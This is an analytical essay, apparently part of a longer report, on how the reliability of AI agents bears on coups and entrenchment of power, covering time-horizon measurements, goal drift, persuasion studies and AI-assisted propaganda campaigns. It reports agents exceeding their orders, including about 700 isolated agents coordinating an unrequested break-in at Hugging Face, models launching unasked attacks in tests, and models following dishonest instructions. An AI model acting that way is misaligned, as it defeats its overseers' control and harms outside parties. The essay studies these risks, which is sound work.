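Correlated errors can help or hurt an attempt, depending on the task. In a chain of ten steps that each succeed 90% of the time, independent errors leave a 35% chance that everything works. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the steps all succeed or fail together, so the chance is 90%. Correlation makes retries less useful, because ten tries with identical errors are no more likely to succeed than one. In volume tasks, it leaves the average output unchanged but makes the result much less predictable.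 With perfectly correlated errors, a campaign of 1,000 posts would have a 90% chance of producing 1,000 usable posts and a 10% chance of producing none.

Human forces have correlated failures too. In Singh's account, officers change sides together because each guesses what the others will do. But they need signals and some time to do this, and plotters can use that time to bargain or threaten. If an AI system refuses a certain order, all its copies may refuse it immediately, wherever they are.

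### Does the risk of failure grow steadily with length?

People usually know how long a task takes but not how many steps it has, and the number of steps depends on how finely you divide the task. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a way to calculate reliability from length alone.

Ord's model measures a task's length by the time a person would need to complete it, however fast the AI works. It assumes that the AI has the same chance of failing in each minute of that time, and that a single failure ruins the task. The AI's success rate therefore falls exponentially with task length, like radioactive decay, and its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is its half-life. An AI with a half-life of one hour succeeds at half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

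The horizon at any other success rate r follows from the half-life:

horizon at r = 50% horizon × log2(1/r).

The logarithm is the number of halvings it takes to get from certain success down to r. For a success rate of 25% it is 2. For 80% it is 0.32, because a fall from 100% to 80% is about a third of a halving. An imaginary system with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of a little over three hours, a 99% horizon of about nine minutes, and a 99.9% horizon of about 52 seconds.

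If this is right, AI that succeeds at day-long tasks half the time would be dependable only for very short ones. A plotter could leave it alone with a long task if failure would do the plot little harm, but only with an extremely short one if failure would end the plot.

The formula's fit to METR's data was decent but not perfect. It predicts that a model's 80% horizon will be about a third as long as its 50% horizon. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that Ord reanalysed, the 80% horizons were between a sixth and a quarter as long as the 50% ones. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, the ratio was about a quarter. METR had too few tasks to measure horizons at success rates such as 95% with any confidence.

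Ord stopped assuming a constant failure rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Another researcher had fitted a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate rise or fall during a task, and found that a falling rate fit best for every AI system he tested. This suggests that an agent becomes less likely to fail at any given moment as it gets further into a task.

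This makes AI look better at very long tasks but worse at short ones. With Ord's typical value for the curve's shape, 0.6, the imaginary ten-hour system has a 99% horizon of about half a minute instead of nine minutes. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concluded that horizons at 99% are "deeply uncertain".

The apparent fall in the failure rate may also be an illusion. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of easy and hard tasks at each length, and the AI gets through each hour of an easy task 95% of the time and each hour of a hard task 50% of the time. It then completes 72.5% of the one-hour tasks, 58% of the two-hour tasks and 49% of the three-hour tasks. These totals make the failure rate seem to fall with each hour, even though it is constant within every task, because easy tasks make up a growing share of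 the successes. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of this kind can't rule out a constant failure rate, or even a rising one. Repeated runs can help by showing how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Using METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no evidence that the failure rate falls during a task. The rate seemed to rise for the five strongest systems in the older of two datasets. The newer dataset gave no clear result for its strongest systems when the analysis included only tasks on which METR had timed people. All of this depends on assumptions that nobody can check with the existing data.

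A more direct test is to lengthen the same kind of task, which *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did over 10,664 runs. A constant chance of failure at each step fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, and the others showed a threshold or a cliff. Strong models stayed almost perfect up to a certain length and then collapsed, so tests on shorter tasks would not have predicted the collapse. The result supports Ord's original idea, but the analysis compared a constant rate only with a threshold and a straight line, not with a slowly falling rate.

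The time a task takes people is also an imperfect measure of how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Tasks that take people equally long can also differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. Jonas Moss argues in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* that accounting for this variation cuts 80% horizons to about a tenth. People who work on METR's estimates disputed that in the comments, and a statistician among them had built a similar model that gave horizons about twice as long as METR's.

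Performance on software tasks is also a poor guide to performance on other work. METR (2026) reports that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight than for software and research tasks. A half-life measured on programming tests is therefore weak evidence of how long a machine could guard a door.

The half-life model is still a useful rough rule for tasks that only need to succeed half or most of the time. It's least dependable at success rates of 99% and above, which is where a plotter would need it for tasks where a failure could end the attempt.

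### Two scales for rating tasks

Given these uncertainties, a precise reliability score for each task would be mostly made up. The value of e is especially hard to estimate because a plot's unnoticed failures leave no record for researchers to count. Two rough scales would better reflect what is known.

The scale for length has three levels: minutes to hours, days to weeks, and months or more. It applies to one unit of work, so a task whose units differ a lot in length needs two ratings. Surveillance, for example, needs one for single messages and one for files on people.

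The scale for cost describes what one ordinary failure does to the whole attempt:

| Cost of one failure | What happens next | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absorbed | The work continues, and nobody has to do anything about the failure | A post praising the government is off topic |
| Recoverable | The plotters lose time, money or people, but can repair the damage or try again | A supply convoy goes to the wrong barracks |
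| Able to end the attempt | The failure may stop the attempt by itself, through exposure or because there is no time to try again | Troops fail to detain the rival president |

When the attempt can absorb a task's failures, the average result matters most. When it can recover from them, the formulas for retries and exposure apply. When a single failure could end the attempt, the risk accumulates with each such task, so even AI that succeeds 99% of the time may be a poor choice if there are many of them.

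The damage from a failure also depends on when it happens. In Seoul, a forty-minute helicopter delay helped the National Assembly vote in time, but the same delay would not matter during a five-year entrenchment. A task can therefore deserve a harsher rating during a coup than in the years afterwards.

Some failures are much worse than ordinary ones. A badly written post does no damage, but a post that reveals the date of a coup might end the coup. A rating for one failure also doesn't account for every copy of a system failing the same way at once. A tax office can absorb one wrong assessment, but if its software gets every assessment wrong at the same time, crowds may gather outside that day.

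The cost scale also counts only harm to the person seizing power. If software confuses two names and the police arrest the wrong man, he may lose years of his life. The failure would still be rated as absorbed, because it may do the ruler no harm and may even help by making the neighbours more afraid.

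## How long can AI agents work before they fail or stray from their instructions?

In tests by METR, the best AI agents complete about half of the software tasks that would take a skilled person two working days. An agent that had to succeed 99 times in 100 could probably be given only tasks that take a person a few minutes, although nobody has measured this directly. Agents can also stray from their instructions, as some of the most capable did in 2026 when they went well beyond what anyone had asked of them.

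### How METR measures time horizons

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who finish. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the results and finds the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed 50% or 80% of the time. It publishes the values for new models in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

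The hours in a 16-hour horizon are a person's working time, so the figure doesn't mean that an agent ran for 16 hours without going wrong. Agents usually finish several times faster.

METR also doesn't count many separate jobs as one long task. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same rule, the censor's 300,000 decisions count as a two-minute task.

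METR times people who are new to the problem, like a freelancer or someone in the first week of a job. The author and investor Ramez Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that an expert who already knew the field might be up to ten times faster. A would-be ruler would compare AI with insiders. A transport officer who has moved the same regiments for ten years may need half an hour for a plan that would take a newcomer most of a day. If the officer were ten times faster than the people METR times, a task that METR rates at 16 hours would take the officer less than two.

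### The latest values

METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart in May 2026. It estimated the model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more and its 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

METR has too few hard tasks to measure the strongest models well. To find a model's limit, it needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it solves, and the strongest models now solve some of the hardest. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR estimated 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The human times for the longest tasks are also uncertain, because when METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

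METR updated the chart on 20 November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on a wider set of tests, some with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the main result from the news site The Information. The strongest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. But most of the figures for how long people take on the new set are estimates, so the one-week figure is no more certain than the 16-hour figure it replaces.

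### What a 99% success rate would require

Mythos Preview has values at two success rates, which allow a rough estimate of its values at higher success rates. Two simple methods give different estimates.

Ord's half-life model predicts an agent's horizon at other success rates from its 50% horizon alone. For a 50% horizon of 16 hours, it predicts an 80% horizon of 5.2 hours, well above the 3.1 hours that METR measured, and a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes.

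The other way is to draw a logistic curve through both measured points. The odds of success are 1 to 1 at 16 hours and 4 to 1 at 3.1 hours, so dividing the task length by 5.2 multiplies the odds by 4. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to 1. Reaching those odds takes about 3.3 such divisions, which shortens the task to about 4 minutes.

| Required success rate | Half-life model | Logistic curve |
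|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 95% | 71 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 16 seconds |

Everything below the 80% row extrapolates beyond the data and is sensitive to small changes in the inputs. Naam gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of 4 hours, which raises the logistic curve's 99% horizon from 4 minutes to about 10. The two methods differ widely for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model. When METR first tested it, it reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. For a 99% success rate, the half-life model gives about four minutes and the logistic curve about seven seconds.

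The critic Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. METR says it doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If the scoring were faulty on one task in a hundred, a perfect agent would appear to succeed 99% of the time. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace to the 50% and 80% horizons, but their current length can't be worked out from their growth rate.

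Both 99% figures also fall between 2 and 30 minutes, the range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. An agent may therefore be nearly as reliable at twenty-minute tasks as at four-minute ones, and one that isn't quite reliable enough at twenty minutes may not do much better on shorter tasks.

On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An operator could try tasks in advance to learn which ones the agent always completes, and rely on it for those. Such trials are easy for dismissal letters but hardly possible for the first hour of a coup.

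### Does greater skill make agents more dependable?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 14 models on two sets of tasks. One consists of general research questions, and in the other the agent deals with simulated customers. They borrowed ideas from fields such as aviation, where engineers care about how a machine fails as well as how often, and used twelve measures in four groups:

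- consistency, or whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task
- robustness, or whether it copes with changes such as a reworded request
- predictability, or whether anyone can tell in advance when it will fail
- safety, or how much harm its failures do.

They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. That matters for the tasks of a takeover because a ruler could work around an agent that fails often but predictably, for instance by assigning the cases it gets wrong to people. The models tested date from early 2026 or earlier, and neither set of tasks resembles government work, so the finding is better evidence about how skill relates to reliability in general than about the agents now on sale.

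A newer figure comes from OpenAI, which launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The model answered 62.5% of a set of questions about spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the model would get about 91% of single attempts right. If it always got the same questions right and the others wrong, it would get 62.5% right. The true rate is presumably in between.

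### Do software horizons carry over to other work?

METR's tasks differ from political work in ways that mostly make the AI look more capable. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences. A computer can score every task automatically, none of the tasks involves other agents who might cooperate or compete, few involve scarce resources, and very few penalize a single mistake. A programmer or an agent in METR's tests can usually undo a mistake and carry on, but an officer who arrests the wrong general can't.

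METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers areas beyond software, including self-driving and using a computer by sight, though with weaker data. METR found similar exponential growth in horizons in these areas, but from very different starting points. Horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. If that gap held for Mythos Preview, its 50% horizon for using a computer by sight would be 10 to 24 minutes. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

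Even within software, agents do worse on real work than on tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

These figures also allow a rough check of the half-life model. If a constant chance of failure gave 46% success at about three hours, success at six hours would be 0.46², or 21%. OpenAI's figure is 35%, so the agents did better on the longer tasks than the model predicts. They seem to have done worse on short ones. The same half-life would give an 80% horizon of about 52 minutes, but Naam calculates only 16 minutes from OpenAI's data, after adjusting upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. His figure for Google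 is nine minutes. He also finds that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times as high as OpenAI's real horizon and 41 times as high as Google's. That gap is too large to ignore, although some of it probably comes from the difference between newcomers and insiders, and his adjustments involve judgement.

The kind of work made as much difference as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of a model, 35% of those that involved launching it, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Current agents seem much better at watching a process and reporting changes, which is closer to surveillance, than at setting one up, which is closer to planning.

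Agents also fall short in other tests of realistic work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research institute Epoch AI gave its own staff's work to six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The research firm SemiAnalysis set long tasks in eleven fields, with a limit of eight hours each. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of them, and every model scored zero in law, as the Turkish technology site Tamindir reports in *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026). SemiAnalysis deliberately left out government work.

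The closest thing to political judgement in METR's tests is a set of open-ended tasks it added in November. METR asked models to design new AI tests for its researchers, who found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that they are improving. METR rated the newest models' designs "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

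A time horizon measured on software tasks is reasonable evidence for the parts of a takeover that resemble software work, such as cyber operations and processing records. It is weak evidence for legal drafting or planning. It is almost no evidence for winning over a general, because nobody can score the attempt until the general has chosen a side.

### Do agents keep to their orders?

METR checks whether an agent has cheated, for example by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work, and can change the run's score if it has. But its time horizons don't separately measure how well agents follow instructions, so evidence on that has to come from other sources.

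Agents can gradually stray from their instructions. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave models a goal in a simulated stock-trading job and then pressured them to pursue a different one. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, in the hardest version of the test, but every model drifted to some extent. As the record of their earlier actions grew, the models became more likely to repeat patterns in it instead of following the original instruction.

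*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) used the same trading simulation and found that newer models resist this pressure better. But many of them drifted too when they started from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. An organisation that passes work from one agent to another could spread a mistake this way.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele et al., 2026) examines whether AI systems that fail are consistently pursuing the wrong thing or behaving erratically. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is consistently wrong, while one that gives a different reading each time you step on it is erratic. The paper defines a model's incoherence as the share of its error that is erratic. The longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. Larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones in several of the experiments, but not all.

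Someone using AI to seize power couldn't correct for erratic failures in advance, as you can with a scale that always reads three kilos too high, but an agent that fails at random might succeed on the next try. Random failure is hard to reconcile with METR's repeated runs, in which agents usually either always succeeded at a task or always failed. The studies used different tasks and measures, so both results may be right.

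#### Agents that exceeded their orders in 2026

In the incidents of 2026, agents disobeyed in a different way, by working hard towards a goal while ignoring the limits on how to reach it.

In July, OpenAI was testing its agents' cyber skills when a group of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without being asked to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them.

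Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. For a plotter who depends on secrecy, such a failure could be far worse than poor work, because the agents attacked an outside company, which raised the alarm before their operator understood what they had done. The agents' disobedience was also correlated, with hundreds of them breaking the same limit together.

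The UK's AI Security Institute later tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier, less capable OpenAI model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

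In September, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Seven weeks later, the company launched GPT-6.2 Astra. It presumably thought the problem had become manageable, but the launch doesn't show how often the new model exceeds its instructions.

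SemiAnalysis's results suggest that agents often break rules when they do this sort of work. Tamindir reports that models broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials. Trivial and serious breaches count equally in that total, and the trials may have been designed to provoke breaches.

All of these cases come from cyber work or from tests that gave agents a difficult goal and plenty of freedom. They are little evidence about a program that sorts letters or writes a paragraph to order, which has few ways to exceed its instructions. They are more worrying for tasks in which an agent chooses its own methods over days. The half-life model doesn't help assess that risk because it treats all failures alike.

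### Will AI refuse to help?

Developers also train their models to disobey some orders. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. It forbids Claude ever to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of the many hands that a seizure of power has always needed, and to refuse such requests, even from Anthropic, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

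The absolute rule covers only the most extreme cases. In other cases, Claude has to judge whether a use of power is legitimate by asking whether the process is fair, whether courts and elections can still hold the person using the power to account, and whether that person acts openly. This is fairly easy when soldiers have surrounded a parliament, but harder during an entrenchment, when many of the steps look lawful and even constitutional lawyers disagree. Claude's constitution covers Anthropic's general models, and the company notes that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

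OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. The December 2025 version prohibits using the company's models for persecution, mass surveillance, or undermining people's participation in civic life. These rules address coups less explicitly than Anthropic's do, but they cover much of what entrenchment involves. OpenAI also instructs its models to stay within an agreed scope when they work on their own, which the agents in July failed to do.

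Safeguards already lower AI models' scores on ordinary tests. SemiAnalysis said that safety filters had hurt the results of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and that GPT-6 Astra came first when SemiAnalysis excluded the three fields where the filters operated.

Written rules are only evidence of what developers intend, and no published test seems to have checked systematically whether current models refuse the orders that a coup would involve. The nearest evidence is about petty dishonesty. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared how often people and AI models followed instructions to cheat, for example by misreporting a die roll or taxable income. The models complied with fully dishonest instructions far more often than the people did. Adding warnings against cheating reduced the models' compliance but usually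 didn't eliminate it. The models tested are now old, and a model that misreports income may still refuse a higher-stakes order, such as drafting a decree to dissolve parliament.

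## Can propaganda be left to AI that makes mistakes?

A person can produce most pieces of propaganda, such as a post, a reply, a short article or an online chat with a voter, in minutes. If METR's results on software tasks carry over to writing, the best current agents may succeed at tasks of that length about 99% of the time, and propaganda rarely needs such high reliability. One muddled post among thousands does a campaign almost no harm, because most people scroll past it and soon see another post.

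Quantity matters partly because people tend to find a statement truer after seeing it several times, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes campaigns that exploit this by posting one message repeatedly across many accounts. A claim repeated in a hundred mediocre posts may therefore be believed more than one made in a single excellent article.

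Before AI, that kind of volume took a large staff. Russia's Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 when it tried to influence the 2016 US election, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. At its height the team published almost 1,000 items a week, and its work reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook alone. Researchers still disagree about what difference it made.

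### AI against expert persuaders

The strongest evidence of AI's persuasive skill comes from text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI model that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with AI about something non-political.

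The human debaters included four world champions, chose the topics themselves, and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Later, 43 of them came back for two four-hour practice sessions with the AI that had beaten them.

| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
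| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI (first two experiments) | 13.9 |

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of factual claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

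Many of those claims were false, but false claims were associated with changes of opinion about as strongly as accurate ones. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

An earlier and larger study shows that AI can persuade people even when many of its claims are inaccurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, then checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. But for one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under the instruction to concentrate on facts, compared with 78% under the other instructions.

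Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions. It would shift opinion by 15.9 points, using about 22 factual claims per conversation, of which about 30% would be false. If the errors were independent, only about one conversation in 2,500 would contain no false claims (0.7^22). An AI with this error rate would almost always fail at a task in which every step has to work, but it would still persuade people more than any other combination in the study.

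False claims don't seem to make the model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but didn't change more minds. The errors therefore don't help an operator, but he can tolerate them, at least while his audience can't check the claims.

The operator also doesn't need a leading developer's cooperation. After extra training for persuasion, a small model that anyone can download was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. If a large company's model refuses to write propaganda, the operator can switch to a weaker model and lose little persuasiveness.

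### A propaganda site before and after AI

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a propaganda site that started using AI. Such a case can help show whether working propagandists find AI useful, which survey experiments don't. The site, DC Weekly, posed as an American news outlet but belonged to an influence operation with ties to Russia. Until 20 September 2023, its operators copied articles from other sites with few changes. From that date, they used an OpenAI model to rewrite articles with a political slant, and apparently also had AI score them for importance.

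The researchers collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023, about 94 a day. After the site switched to AI, its daily output was 2.4 times that of the busier part of the earlier period. The site had slowed down shortly before the switch, so a comparison with those weeks would have exaggerated the gain. The range of topics also widened, and in a survey experiment the AI-assisted articles were as persuasive as the older ones. However, something else may have changed inside the operation at the same time, and the study covers only one site.

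The published text sometimes included the model's working notes, such as a statement that the article took a critical and cynical tone towards American support for Ukraine, or that OpenAI's software had written the piece. Presumably nobody was reading every article before publication.

The operators could tolerate this because most of the articles were there only to make the site look like a newspaper, so that a dozen or so carefully crafted false stories would seem to come from a legitimate source. One of these, a story that President Zelensky of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts, spread to tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress. A stray note did little harm in a rewritten crime report but might have discredited the yacht story.

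### How many people real campaigns reach

AI companies publish reports on the propagandists they catch using their models. In 2025, Anthropic described a service for hire that used Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts for political clients. The service also let Claude make tactical decisions about how the accounts engaged with others, and it reached tens of thousands of real accounts, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025).

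Three OpenAI reports give more detail about audiences. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers the first three campaigns in the table below, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers the fourth, and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers the last. OpenAI rates impact on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (activity that stays on one platform) to 6.

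| Campaign | Audience | Breakout Scale |
|---|---|---|
| "Trolling Stone", in defence of an alleged cult leader arrested in Argentina | A few hundred followers per page and single-digit reactions per post, but some articles on regional news sites | 4 |
| "No Bell", pro-Russian articles about Africa | About 3,000 followers on one page and almost none on three others, but articles on mainstream African news sites | 4 |
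| "Fish Food", posts for Rybar, a Russian network | Many accounts with tens of thousands of followers; 1.4 million subscribers on Rybar's main channel | 3 |
| Promotion of the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" | Few views per post; about 10,000 to 20,000 subscribers on each of several channels | 3 |
| "Tech and Tariffs", Chinese posts against US policy | Little or no visible reaction | 1 |

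In Fish Food, a single request to ChatGPT produced seven posts, and six different accounts on X published six of them. The most popular post got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 on an account with 827. The text was of much the same quality in all six, so the difference in views probably came from the audiences the accounts already had.

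A president who controls the state broadcaster already has an audience and can publish under his own name instead of disguising the source, so AI could probably add more to his propaganda than the poor results of foreign campaigns suggest. The record is also skewed because companies can report only the campaigns they detect on their own services. OpenAI found that one large Chinese operation relied partly on Chinese models running on the operation's own machines, where no American company could monitor their use.

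These campaigns don't seem to need the newest AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes influence operations and six other kinds of misuse, and the users include state propaganda institutions. Only one of its cases, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models. Tighter safeguards on those models may partly explain this.

### What exposure costs

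Mistakes do help investigators. The International Burke Institute's website called Germany's traffic-light coalition the "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for traffic light, so a program had probably translated the text from a Slavic language. A related channel promised readers "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". Someone in the No Bell campaign had apparently removed the dashes from an AI-written article on a Ghanaian news site to hide its origin, and left a garbled sentence.

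The larger leaks came from using another company's AI at all. OpenAI uncovered the whole Burke Institute campaign after looking into some AI-written posts. In another case, a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish status reports. The reports described a programme with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, which worked to discredit and silence critics of the Communist Party. This leak happened because OpenAI could read what the user submitted, not because ChatGPT made a mistake.

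When the BBC exposed DC Weekly in December 2023, its operators lost only the name. Over the following months, several near-identical sites appeared, each posing as the newspaper of a different American city. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports that the Russian campaign of that name was active again a year after OpenAI exposed it, and was also using other companies' AI tools. The Chinese user also asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, and the campaign apparently went ahead without it. By the user's own count, platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

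Some propagandists invite exposure. The pro-Russian campaign Operation Overload emails its fakes to hundreds of newsrooms and fact-checkers and asks them to investigate, according to Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. Even a debunking shows the fake to new readers. Others use AI openly, which leaves nothing to expose. An interview study in Taiwan and India, also called *Generative Propaganda*, found that Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks.

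All the exposed operators were beyond the reach of the people who caught them. OpenAI can close an account, but it can't arrest anyone in Moscow. If a colonel runs a covert campaign against his own government before a coup, however, the secret police might notice his mistakes. A leaked note that loses a foreign propagandist one website could send the colonel to prison.

### From changed opinions to power

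Even very persuasive AI may do little for a would-be ruler, because its effect can fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

Conversations also need willing listeners. The participants in the experiments were paid volunteers, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. If one citizen in a hundred had such a conversation with a government chatbot, and the effect was the same as in the experiments, average opinion across the country would move by about 0.13 points at first and by about 0.02 points some months later. A ruler could repeat the conversations, but they would mostly reach the same people.

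People whose opinions have been changed may also still not obey. The fourth experiment came closest to measuring behaviour, by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. That is a large difference in skill, but giving away part of a bonus is much easier than informing on a neighbour or enforcing an illegal decree. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how participants responded to a new request. If Singh is right, soldiers in a coup also care more about which side will win than about which side they like.

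However, a ruler may not need anyone to believe his propaganda. An unpopular president can stay in office if his opponents can't agree on what happened, or if they stop speaking. Wack and colleagues point out that a campaign that only wants to flood a conversation doesn't need credible content. Errors matter even less in such a campaign, and contradictions between posts may add to the confusion.

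The Chinese programme shows how propagandists can try to silence a critic without persuading anyone. Its operators claimed to have provoked the dissident Hui Bo into arguments on X, then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. They also claimed to have created dozens of copies of his account. OpenAI couldn't confirm that the complaints were sent, but it found that X had restricted his real account and that searches for his name turned up the copies.

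This reply works better for entrenchment than for a coup. Confused people mostly carry on as before, which helps a ruler already in office. Confusion can also help plotters in the first hours, but a coup soon requires officers and officials to be fairly sure who is in charge.

### Announcing that the coup has succeeded

The plotters' announcement is meant to create that certainty. It is propaganda in the sense that it may be false and aims to change what people do, but it differs from a campaign of posts in almost every way that affects error tolerance. It is a single message sent at one moment, and its most important readers are a few hundred officers who will decide within hours whether to go along.

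Averages don't help with a coup announcement, because a single flaw can decide whether anyone joins. The two imaginary officers from earlier both join if they put the coup's chances at 70%. If an implausible detail in the announcement leaves them at 35%, neither joins, because even the one who prefers the plotters needs better than 40%. Halving the effect of an ordinary post barely hurts a campaign, since one post has so little effect anyway, but halving the officers' estimate loses the plotters both officers and everyone who was waiting to see what those two would do.

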